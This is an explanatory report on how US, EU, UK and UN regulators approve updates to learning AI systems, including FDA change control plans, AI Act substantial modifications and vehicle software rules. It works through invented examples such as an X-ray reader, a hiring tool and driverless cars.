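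The objection still helps separate good revisions from worrying ones when a system changes every month. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. "The detector misses 1% of people" goes out of date at the next release, but "The robots run only detectors that have passed the release test" can stay true for years, even though the test report behind it changes every month. The argument is working as intended if the manufacturer only has to replace reports. If it also has to rewrite the reasoning every month, the critics are probably right about that safety case, and the manufacturer should slow down its releases until it understands why the reasoning keeps changing.

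Without waiting for accidents, researchers could test at least part of the argument for maintaining safety cases. They could give two groups of engineers the same ten changes to a robot, including adding a detector that slows down its monitor, with one group using a traced safety case and the other only the ordinary design documents. Counting the dangerous side effects each group missed would provide better evidence than common sense, though it would not prove that fewer patients get hurt.

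## Getting changes approved for medical devices

A manufacturer that has tested an update and corrected its safety case may still need a regulator's permission to install it. American law defines a medical device mainly by its use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that reads X-rays needs permission, but the hospital's delivery robots would probably not need it as medical devices, because they only carry supplies.

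The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change alters what a device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can change how many cases it misses, so retraining may well require a new submission. If a manufacturer retrained every three months and each review took four months, a new version would be ready before the FDA had decided on the previous one.

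In 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials said that the law covers every type of device and that a plan is optional.

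The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024. It issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). That version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), still asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, the methods for making them and their likely effects.

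### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. FDA officials advise keeping the list short and including only changes the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make those changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA suggests a table that links every change to the methods that apply to it, so that a reviewer can spot a change that has no test. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes the agency's definition of test data, which must never have been used to train the model and should generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training data. Otherwise, a model that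 had learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner could pass because the test images came from the same scanner.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. It compares every modified version with the original authorised device, and this fixed reference helps to prevent bio-creep. The manufacturer also has to consider side effects on the rest of the device, such as the slowdown that the larger detector caused in the robots' safety monitor.

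### Which changes suit a plan

A change in a plan should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and must keep it within its intended use. FDA officials describe three kinds that are generally suitable for AI-enabled devices:

- Better measured performance, for example from retraining on new data of the same type, from the same population of patients.
- New sources of input, such as another make of scanner that produces the same kind of signal.
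- Certain changes in use, such as authorising the device for a subgroup of the original patients after the manufacturer has collected enough data on that subgroup.

The third kind could help patients whom the original data represented poorly. A manufacturer with too few X-rays of people over 90 could leave out that age group at first, then use the plan to add it once it had the evidence.

A participant in the webinar asked whether a plan could cover replacing a conventional algorithm with AI. MiRa Jacobs of the FDA thought it might, depending on the device, but her colleague Nicholas Petrick warned that an AI model might need very different studies from those behind the old algorithm. His caution seems right, because the FDA would be approving a test protocol for a kind of software that the manufacturer had not yet built for that device.

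### Automatic and local changes

A plan has to state whether a person or the software will make each change. The FDA calls automatic changes "continuous learning" and allows them in principle, but regards them as more complex. It recommends clear limits on their range and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before submitting.

This label covers both online learning and automated retraining, in which software tests each new model and releases it only if it passes. The FDA expects every change to meet criteria fixed in advance, so online learning could probably satisfy a plan only if the manufacturer had shown beforehand that every setting the device could reach was safe.

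Manufacturers also have to state in the plan whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. Local changes can make a model fit a hospital's patients better, but they create more versions. A device with 40 local versions, each updated four times a year, would produce 160 versions annually. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum suggests in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that manufacturers describe how they will deploy, monitor, verify and document local versions independently, and how they will work with each hospital.

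A single hospital may have too few cases to test its own version. If a test needed 1,500 X-rays showing a collapsed lung, a hospital that saw one a week would take about 29 years to collect them. The manufacturer could more realistically keep the model the same everywhere and let each hospital adjust one setting, such as how suspicious an X-ray must look before the software flags it. Hospitals would have to stay within a range the manufacturer had tested on data from many hospitals.

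### What users learn about changes

The FDA recommends that labelling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may affect the device's performance, inputs or use. As changes take effect, the labelling should describe each one and how the manufacturer made it, summarise current performance and the data used, and explain how users will hear about updates. The FDA also recommends that the public summary of its decision list the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each version must reach.

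An update notice should describe the kinds of error that have changed, because doctors, like the hospital's porters, form habits around a device. If a radiologist knows that the software often misses small collapsed lungs near the top of the chest, she may check there herself. An update that misses them lower down could leave her checking the wrong place, even if it misses fewer overall. She could not tell this from a new version number.

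### When a new submission is still necessary

Under the plan, a manufacturer may skip the submission only if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, including its acceptance criteria. If the change is not in the plan, the FDA's ordinary rules apply, and a minor change may still need no submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission.

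The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a submission, which keeps a manufacturer from lowering the pass mark on its own after an update fails.

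### A model plan for an invented X-ray reader

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. In the trials for its authorisation, it flagged 92% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged. A short plan for retraining it might contain these commitments:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
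|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the same model up to four times a year to find more collapsed lungs in adults, using the same type of X-ray |
| Training data | X-rays from 12 hospitals; two radiologists label each one, and a third settles disagreements |
| Test data | New X-rays from five other hospitals, with the same labelling: 1,500 with a collapsed lung and 3,000 without |
| Overall limits | Flag at least 1,370 of the 1,500, and wrongly flag at most 330 of the 3,000 |
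| Subgroup limits | Flag at least 542 of 600 collapsed lungs in each of three groups: women, people over 75, and patients too ill to leave their beds |
| Release | Tell hospitals two weeks ahead; run the new version silently beside the old one for two weeks; use it in two hospitals for a month, then in all of them |
| Rollback | Reinstall the previous version within a day if the new one misses ten or more collapsed lungs in any hospital's batch of 50 |

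The pass marks allow for luck in the choice of X-rays. A version that finds only 90% of collapsed lungs has less than a 5% chance of reaching 1,370, while one that matches the authorised 92% has about an 84% chance. The subgroup limits are looser because each group has fewer X-rays. A version that reaches 542 probably finds more than 88% of the collapsed lungs in that group. The groups overlap, so a bedridden woman of 80 belongs to all three.

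The rollback rule works because radiologists read every X-ray anyway, and their reports show what the software missed. A version that still finds 92% would miss ten or more in fewer than 1% of batches. As with the robots' detector, the manufacturer should also keep a working copy of the authorised version and run it on each new test set.

If the next retrained version flags 1,398 of the 1,500, wrongly flags 290 of the 3,000, and passes in all three groups, the manufacturer can record the results, update the labelling and start the release without a new submission. If it flags only 1,361, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even though retraining is a permitted change.

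The manufacturer might also want the software to read children's X-rays. The plan covers only adults, so this change would need a new submission even if the test results were excellent. The FDA would have to consider whether the training labels and subgroup limits are right for children, and what the consequences of a missed finding would be for a child.

FDA officials gave a similar pair of examples in their webinar. Their hypothetical device highlights possible cancers in live images after the patient has received an imaging drug. The plan allows retraining to make the device faster, provided its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The plan would cover a version that works 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. Using the device with a different dosing schedule for the drug would need a submission, because the plan does not mention the dose and the change could significantly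 affect safety.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and his colleagues found that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. The first of these came in the third quarter of 2023. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the team called the low number a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

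The figure has several possible explanations. About two-thirds of the study period came before the final guidance, and some manufacturers may never intend to retrain their models. Others may find a plan too much work. A company with a device already on sale generally has to make a new submission to add a plan, and IMDRF warns that plans make the initial submission more complex for both the manufacturer and the regulator. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the other 751 devices have changed since authorisation, and how many changes their makers abandoned because of the paperwork.

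Dabek's team also found that 90% of the 43 plans listed the modifications, 83% gave a protocol, 74% explained how the manufacturer would notify users, and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. Among those with a notification plan, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, a third included notices in the device's interface, and only 30% used direct correspondence. A radiologist is unlikely to reread the instructions every three months, so an on-screen notice or a message would probably reach more users.

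These figures do not separate automatic changes from manual ones, so they cannot show whether any authorised device learns online without a release step. FDA officials confirmed in the webinar that such a device could have a plan, but gave no example.

### Generative AI and the FDA's 2026 proposals

Generative AI makes it harder to list changes in advance. A device that answers patients' questions may be built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. If that company updates its model, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

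On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. The agency suggests assessing the devices' competence with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, an approach loosely modelled on the training and evaluation of doctors. Manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not draft guidance and does not change current requirements.

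The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. This has some merit, because no test before release can cover every conversation with a patient. But it would expose patients to risks the FDA had not measured, so it is reasonable only if monitoring can detect harm quickly and somebody can withdraw the device.

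The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change plans for devices in general. Manufacturers do not have to wait for that guidance, because the 2022 law already lets the FDA authorise a plan for any device.

### The British approach

The UK's regulator, the MHRA, supports the same basic idea. It worked with the FDA and Health Canada to develop guiding principles, which the British government publishes as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices*. The principles define a plan by the same three elements and present it as a way for regulation to keep pace with changes in these devices. They also note that countries may implement plans differently.

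Agreement on principles does not make an American plan valid in Britain. IMDRF notes that some countries may not accept such plans, and that differences between countries could complicate a manufacturer's strategy. If the X-ray reader were sold in two countries and only one recognised its plan, the manufacturer would have to delay each update in the other country or maintain two versions. Running two versions would double the monitoring and make rollback harder, so a common approach would improve safety as well as reduce paperwork.

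The MHRA also works with developers on regulatory problems in a trial scheme called the AI Airlock. American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a Boston conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Objections to change plans

Approving a vague plan, such as one to "improve performance by retraining", could permit almost any change. IMDRF says plans should be "focused and bounded", with changes specific enough for a regulator to judge their safety. If problems with a plan remain unresolved, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device without it.

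Even a specific plan can cover too many versions. The X-ray plan has no end date, so one review could cover 20 releases in five years. According to Innolitics' transcript, the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan were adequate, although it will ask for a summary of them if the manufacturer makes a later submission. If the manufacturer never makes one, the FDA might never have reason to look at the combined result. An expiry date, or a limit on the total number of releases, would fix this with little added burden.

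A harder problem is that the manufacturer chooses the test data, runs the test and decides whether its own update has passed. Using images from other hospitals makes the test more realistic, but the manufacturer is still judging its own product. The FDA's legal powers discourage cheating but do little to prevent honest mistakes or a generous reading of a borderline X-ray. For devices whose errors can kill, an outside laboratory could hold the test images and report the result to both the manufacturer and the regulator. This would add cost and some delay, but far less than a full submission for every update.

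Hospitals may also be unable to tell whether an update works for their own patients. Under the X-ray plan, a hospital that sees one collapsed lung a week would need almost a year to fill a batch of 50, and the manufacturer could have released three more versions by then. The manufacturer can find a general fault much sooner by pooling results from all its customers, but pooling could hide a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner. The manufacturer could look for such faults by running the old and new versions on the same X-rays at each hospital and asking a radiologist to check every disagreement. Even a small hospital takes many chest X-rays a week, so a sudden rise in disagreements could show up within days. This check would miss errors that both versions make, and a hospital without a radiologist to spare would need the manufacturer to pay for one.

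## Getting changes approved under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act lets companies plan changes to an AI system in advance, much as a PCCP does for American medical devices. The Act covers many more kinds of product, including software that sorts job applications. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets EU requirements. Some later changes require a new assessment.

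### The test for a change

A provider can find out whether a change needs a new assessment by asking three questions in order:

1. Is the system high-risk? This depends on what people use it for, or on whether it is, or helps to keep safe, a product that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. If the system is not high-risk, the other two questions don't arise, although a company that later gives it a high-risk purpose brings it under the high-risk rules.
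2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the system does not need a new one.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter its intended purpose? An unplanned change that does either is a substantial modification, and the system needs a new assessment.

The last two questions follow the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23). The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, so retraining could affect several of them at once. Article 3(23) applies when a change has affected compliance. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance. The difference matters because a provider can't know whether retraining has affected compliance until it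 tests the new version.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes, and describes the learning as automatic adaptation. That description clearly fits online learning. It may not fit a developer who retrains a model and releases it as an update, but under the general definition, that update is not a substantial modification either if the provider planned the retraining.

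The exception removes only the need for a new assessment, so a provider could still break the law even if every change was in its plan. Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops that spread biased outputs. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies.

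Providers do the new assessment themselves for recruitment tools and most other systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. AI in a medical device goes through the procedure in medical device law, which often requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products.

### Retraining a recruitment tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through several cases. CERRE is a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. Companies like these would gain from lenient rules on updates, though CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents. The paper, by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, also suggests a periodic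 check on updates, which would give such companies more work.

In one case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but the tool's relative performance across demographic groups may change slightly.

As an invented example, suppose the tool originally shortlisted 80% of suitable men and 78% of suitable women. The provider planned to retrain it yearly, provided the gap between these rates never exceeded four percentage points. After one retraining, the tool shortlists 86% of suitable men and 77% of suitable women. If there are equal numbers of suitable men and women, the overall rate has improved from 79% to 81.5%, but the gap has grown to nine points, so the new version is outside the plan.

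The retailer then has to decide whether the change affects compliance. It probably does, because the Act requires providers to look for bias in their data and deal with it. The retailer's simplest option is to keep using the old version until it knows why the gap grew. Using the new version anyway would probably count as a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would become the tool's provider and have to carry out the new assessment.

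The original provider would have to help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists what the provider must supply where relevant, including technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the original provider about the modification, as CERRE points out, so the company that knows most about the tool's weaknesses might never learn of the change.

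Retraining on past applications also creates a feedback loop if the tool chose which applicants the retailer interviewed, because the retailer has no evidence of how well the rejected applicants would have done. The duty to deal with such loops would still apply even if the plan covered the retraining.

Schnurr considers other changes to the same tool:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
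|---|---|
| Using the tool to choose employees for promotion, with attendance records and a new video feature | Likely, if the first assessment did not anticipate it |
| Using it for every job the retailer advertises | Unclear, because the purpose is wider but is still recruitment |
| Adjusting the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
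| Replacing the general-purpose AI model inside it with a newer one | It depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement |

The provider could resolve much of the uncertainty by testing the full range of settings it offers before the first assessment and locking the rest. Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for, because the provider may have to describe the effects of a model that another company has not yet built.

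### A permitted update that harms another system

Even a well-planned change can cause trouble when other systems use the output. Schnurr's second case is a hospital that has connected four AI systems from different companies to help care for surgical patients:

- A risk model estimates each patient's chance of dying within 30 days or having a major complication.
- An anaesthesia adviser suggests drug doses and is more cautious with high-risk patients.
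- A ward alarm warns staff when a patient's vital signs get worse. It uses strict thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms.
- A bed planner uses the ward alarm's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The risk model's provider recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm may now receive scores unlike those their makers used to validate them.

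Suppose the old risk model classed 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk, and the new one classes 200. The ward alarm now uses looser thresholds for 100 more patients. If ten of them get worse, and the alarm detects 90% of such cases with strict thresholds but only 70% with loose ones, it will miss three instead of one. The risk model's tests would show only an improvement. The alarm's maker has changed nothing, so it has no reason to repeat its tests.

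The law only partly addresses this. Article 72 requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems. However, the risk model's provider may not know what the hospital has connected to it, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. That rule helps determine whether a combination is high-risk, but not who must retest it after an update.

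The hospital is in the best position to find the problem because it can see the whole chain. It could run the old and new risk models on the same recent patients. If 100 in every 1,000 would move to a lower risk class, the makers of the other systems could check their thresholds before the switch. The risk model's provider would have to give the hospital notice and keep the old version available, so the hospital should ask for both in the contract.

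### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Companies do not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for systems that change are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
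| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring systems in service |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when an update would make it safer. The treatment of planned retraining is unclear, because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act in which the provider could have planned it.

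Providers also lack official advice on what counts as a substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to CERRE. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. These draft guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes to them, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

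Schnurr wants the guidelines on modification to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with performance thresholds where possible. He suggests learning from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its criteria for software updates include whether an update opens new routes for an attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A similar criterion for learning systems could be whether retraining has made errors more common in any group, which engineers would find easier to apply than a general question about compliance.

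Harmonised standards should eventually help too, because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) found in May that three were available as drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, while most were still in preparation.

Some deployers will have to write their own assessment of how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. They must complete it before using the system and update it if relevant details change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

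### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The invented hospital robots are machinery, so their manufacturer mainly has to follow the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partially, through machine learning, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard.

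The regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve and set limits on the machine's safety functions. The machine may not create settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning. Its controls must keep it within its defined task and the space where it is meant to move. The robots' learned corridor speeds could meet these conditions if a fixed monitor ensures that the robots always have enough room to stop.

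The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is less clear how it would apply to the person detector. The manufacturer could argue that a detector that stays frozen between monthly releases does not evolve by itself. An inspector could reply that it partially does, since each release is trained on data the robots recorded. The answer would matter less if the manufacturer relied on the fixed monitor and its separate distance sensor to prevent collisions. This would also make it easier to prove the robots safe, so the legal incentive here is a good one.

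Before the Omnibus, the manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Union has now moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex for products regulated mainly through their own laws. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's existing rules on learning machines will apply without these additions.

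The additions must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43(4), so the exception for planned learning may not carry over. However, the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so a planned update could still avoid a new assessment.

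The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component by excluding AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The robots learn corridor speeds to make deliveries faster, but a robot that learns to drive too fast can injure somebody. The manufacturer should therefore expect this learning to count as a safety component unless another part of the robot reliably prevents the harm.

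A manufacturer may want to try an update on ten robots before releasing it to all 200. CERRE points out that a trial within a system already in use could legally count as either research or deployment of a modified system. The Omnibus lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery under a plan agreed with an authority. Countries that do should make short, limited trials easy to arrange, because otherwise manufacturers will have a reason to skip the stage where a bad update does the least harm.

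### Liability for what a product learns

A company can follow all these rules and still have to pay compensation if its product injures somebody. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

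A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A robot manufacturer therefore couldn't escape liability just by showing that nobody had programmed the speed at which the robot hit a patient.

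A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates itself or through another company. Suppose the robots' manufacturer learned in March that the detector was missing wheelchair users and had still not released a fix in June. If a robot then hit a wheelchair user, the manufacturer could be liable because of the missing update. But if the hospital's engineers had substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control, the hospital could be liable as a manufacturer.

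### How much a plan should cover

The directive gives manufacturers a reason to fix faults quickly, but they may delay a fix that requires a new conformity assessment. How often this happens depends largely on how many kinds of change the original plan covers.

Schnurr warns that defining substantial modification too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems, and he wants routine changes to generally fall outside the definition. He also acknowledges a concern that leniency towards individual updates could undermine the rules. To address this, he suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to companies' work.

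His worry about discouraging improvements is strongest where a notified body has to approve the change. Suppose a medical device's plan covers only yearly retraining, and its maker discovers a dangerous fault that retraining cannot fix. Waiting months for approval would leave patients exposed to the fault. The delay should be shorter for a recruitment tool, because the provider does the new assessment itself. CERRE explains that, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, companies also need not repeat tests on anything the modification has not affected.

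A broad plan is most dangerous where the provider assesses itself, because no outside body has to read the plan before the tool goes on sale. A recruitment company could declare that it will "retrain the tool as new data become available" and treat the version with the nine-point gap as a planned change. Recital 128 is a good argument against this, because it requires the provider to have assessed planned changes, and nobody can assess a change described so vaguely. But an authority might notice the problem only after a complaint. The guidelines should therefore require the most precise plans from providers that assess themselves.

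A plan can be precise without being restrictive if it sets limits on results instead of listing every technical change. Those limits should be relative to the version in the first assessment, to prevent bio-creep, in which small declines from one version to the next add up. A provider should also plan emergency measures, such as restricting where a system operates or restoring an earlier assessed version, so that it can take them immediately while it seeks approval for a permanent fix.

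## Getting changes approved for road vehicles and aircraft

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of car before selling it. The authority checks a sample, and every car the factory builds must match it. A driverless car may then receive new software every few weeks, so regulators have had to settle which updates need approval and who decides.

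A hypothetical update shows how the rules differ. A company limits its driverless cars to 45 km/h on unlit roads because their detector may not recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing until the car is 40 m away. The company retrains the detector on a year of night recordings, and it then recognises the same pedestrian at 60 m. The cars react in half a second and brake at 5 m/s², so they need about 22 m to stop from 45 km/h and 36 m from 60 km/h. The company could install the new detector and keep the 45 km/h limit, or install it and raise the limit to 60 km/h. At the higher speed, a car would have only 4 m to spare if the new detector turned out no better than the old one.

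### Software updates under UN Regulation No. 156

Governments agree on common vehicle rules in WP.29, a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Their rules on software updates, Regulation No. 156, took effect in January 2021. A manufacturer needs approval for the vehicle type and a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, according to the Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). The authority can check the procedures at any time and withdraw the certificate if they no longer comply.

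For each update, the manufacturer has to work out and record whether it affects any approved system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists what to consider, including whether the approval documents need changing, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", and whether a changed function affects the approval. The manufacturer must also identify other systems that depend on the updated one, which could expose a fault like the hospital robots' slowed safety monitor.

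Raising the cars' speed limit would almost certainly affect the approval if the authority had tested them at night only up to 45 km/h. It is less clear whether installing the detector alone would affect it. The car would have the same functions and limits, but the old test results came from a network with different weights. A cautious manufacturer would ask the authority, but another might record that nothing relevant had changed.

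The software identification number would not necessarily show that choice. A manufacturer that uses these numbers has to change one only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number could run different versions of the detector. After a crash, investigators would need the manufacturer's records, which must identify the exact software behind each number and include data for checking that nobody has altered it.

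UN working groups are tightening this system. A revised version of Regulation 156 makes the numbers mandatory for updates after a car's registration, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks international vehicle rules. Another proposal would add matching provisions to 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) shows that delegates discussed the proposal in September 2026 and put a revised text on the agenda for their next session.

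Regulation 156 relies mainly on audits. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, says on its *Cyber Security and Software Updating* page that it assesses the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people involved. An audit can show that a company tests every update and keeps good records, but an auditor who reviews the procedures every three years will not have examined most of the models released under them.

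### The UN regulation on automated driving

A newer regulation, No. 185, covers how an automated system drives. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that WP.29 voted for it on 24 June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement objected within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China.

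Under the regulation, the manufacturer must submit a safety case rather than show that its system reaches a single performance figure set for all systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the companion text has no such figure either. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, the policies and responsibilities by which it controls risk. UN News (2026) reports that auditors will check this management system over the automated system's whole life. Simulators and other test tools must meet credibility criteria. The co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

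After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. Draft guidance ties some of these reports to the safety case. For example, the manufacturer would report a car that didn't reach a safe state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder after a fault, in the way its safety case describes. Such reports are useful because they test a specific prediction and don't depend on anybody being hurt.

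Authorities have little experience of using such data to judge an update. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes in-service safety assessment as still conceptual. The European Commission has tested two possible warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on recordings that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they scored 0.883 and 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are good, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than detecting from ordinary driving that a recent update has made crashes slightly more likely.

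Delegates have postponed much of the question of updates. Their work list for the next phase includes "system updates and thresholds", the adaptation of software parameters, and driving systems built as one end-to-end AI model. They have until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. In the meantime, the manufacturer of the night-driving cars would use the Regulation 156 procedure to judge whether its update affected the approval, and would have to keep its safety case consistent with the new detector.

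The Netherlands has proposed that auditors assess a company's "AI management system", which covers its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. The company would then not need a new approval each time it retrained a model. The proposal resembles the change plans for American medical devices, except that those plans contain pass marks for each new version. An audited company could follow every procedure and still choose a lenient test. The Dutch proposal would be safer if the authority also approved the limits that each version had to meet, such as the distance at which it must recognise a pedestrian at night.

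None of this permits cars to learn on the road. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes regulated automotive safety systems as not being trained incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the developer must test and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. The document is descriptive and may not be binding, but it shows that the drafters are writing rules for periodic retraining rather than online learning.

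### The same update in Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation for self-driving to the ordinary approval of the vehicle. A company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish reports.

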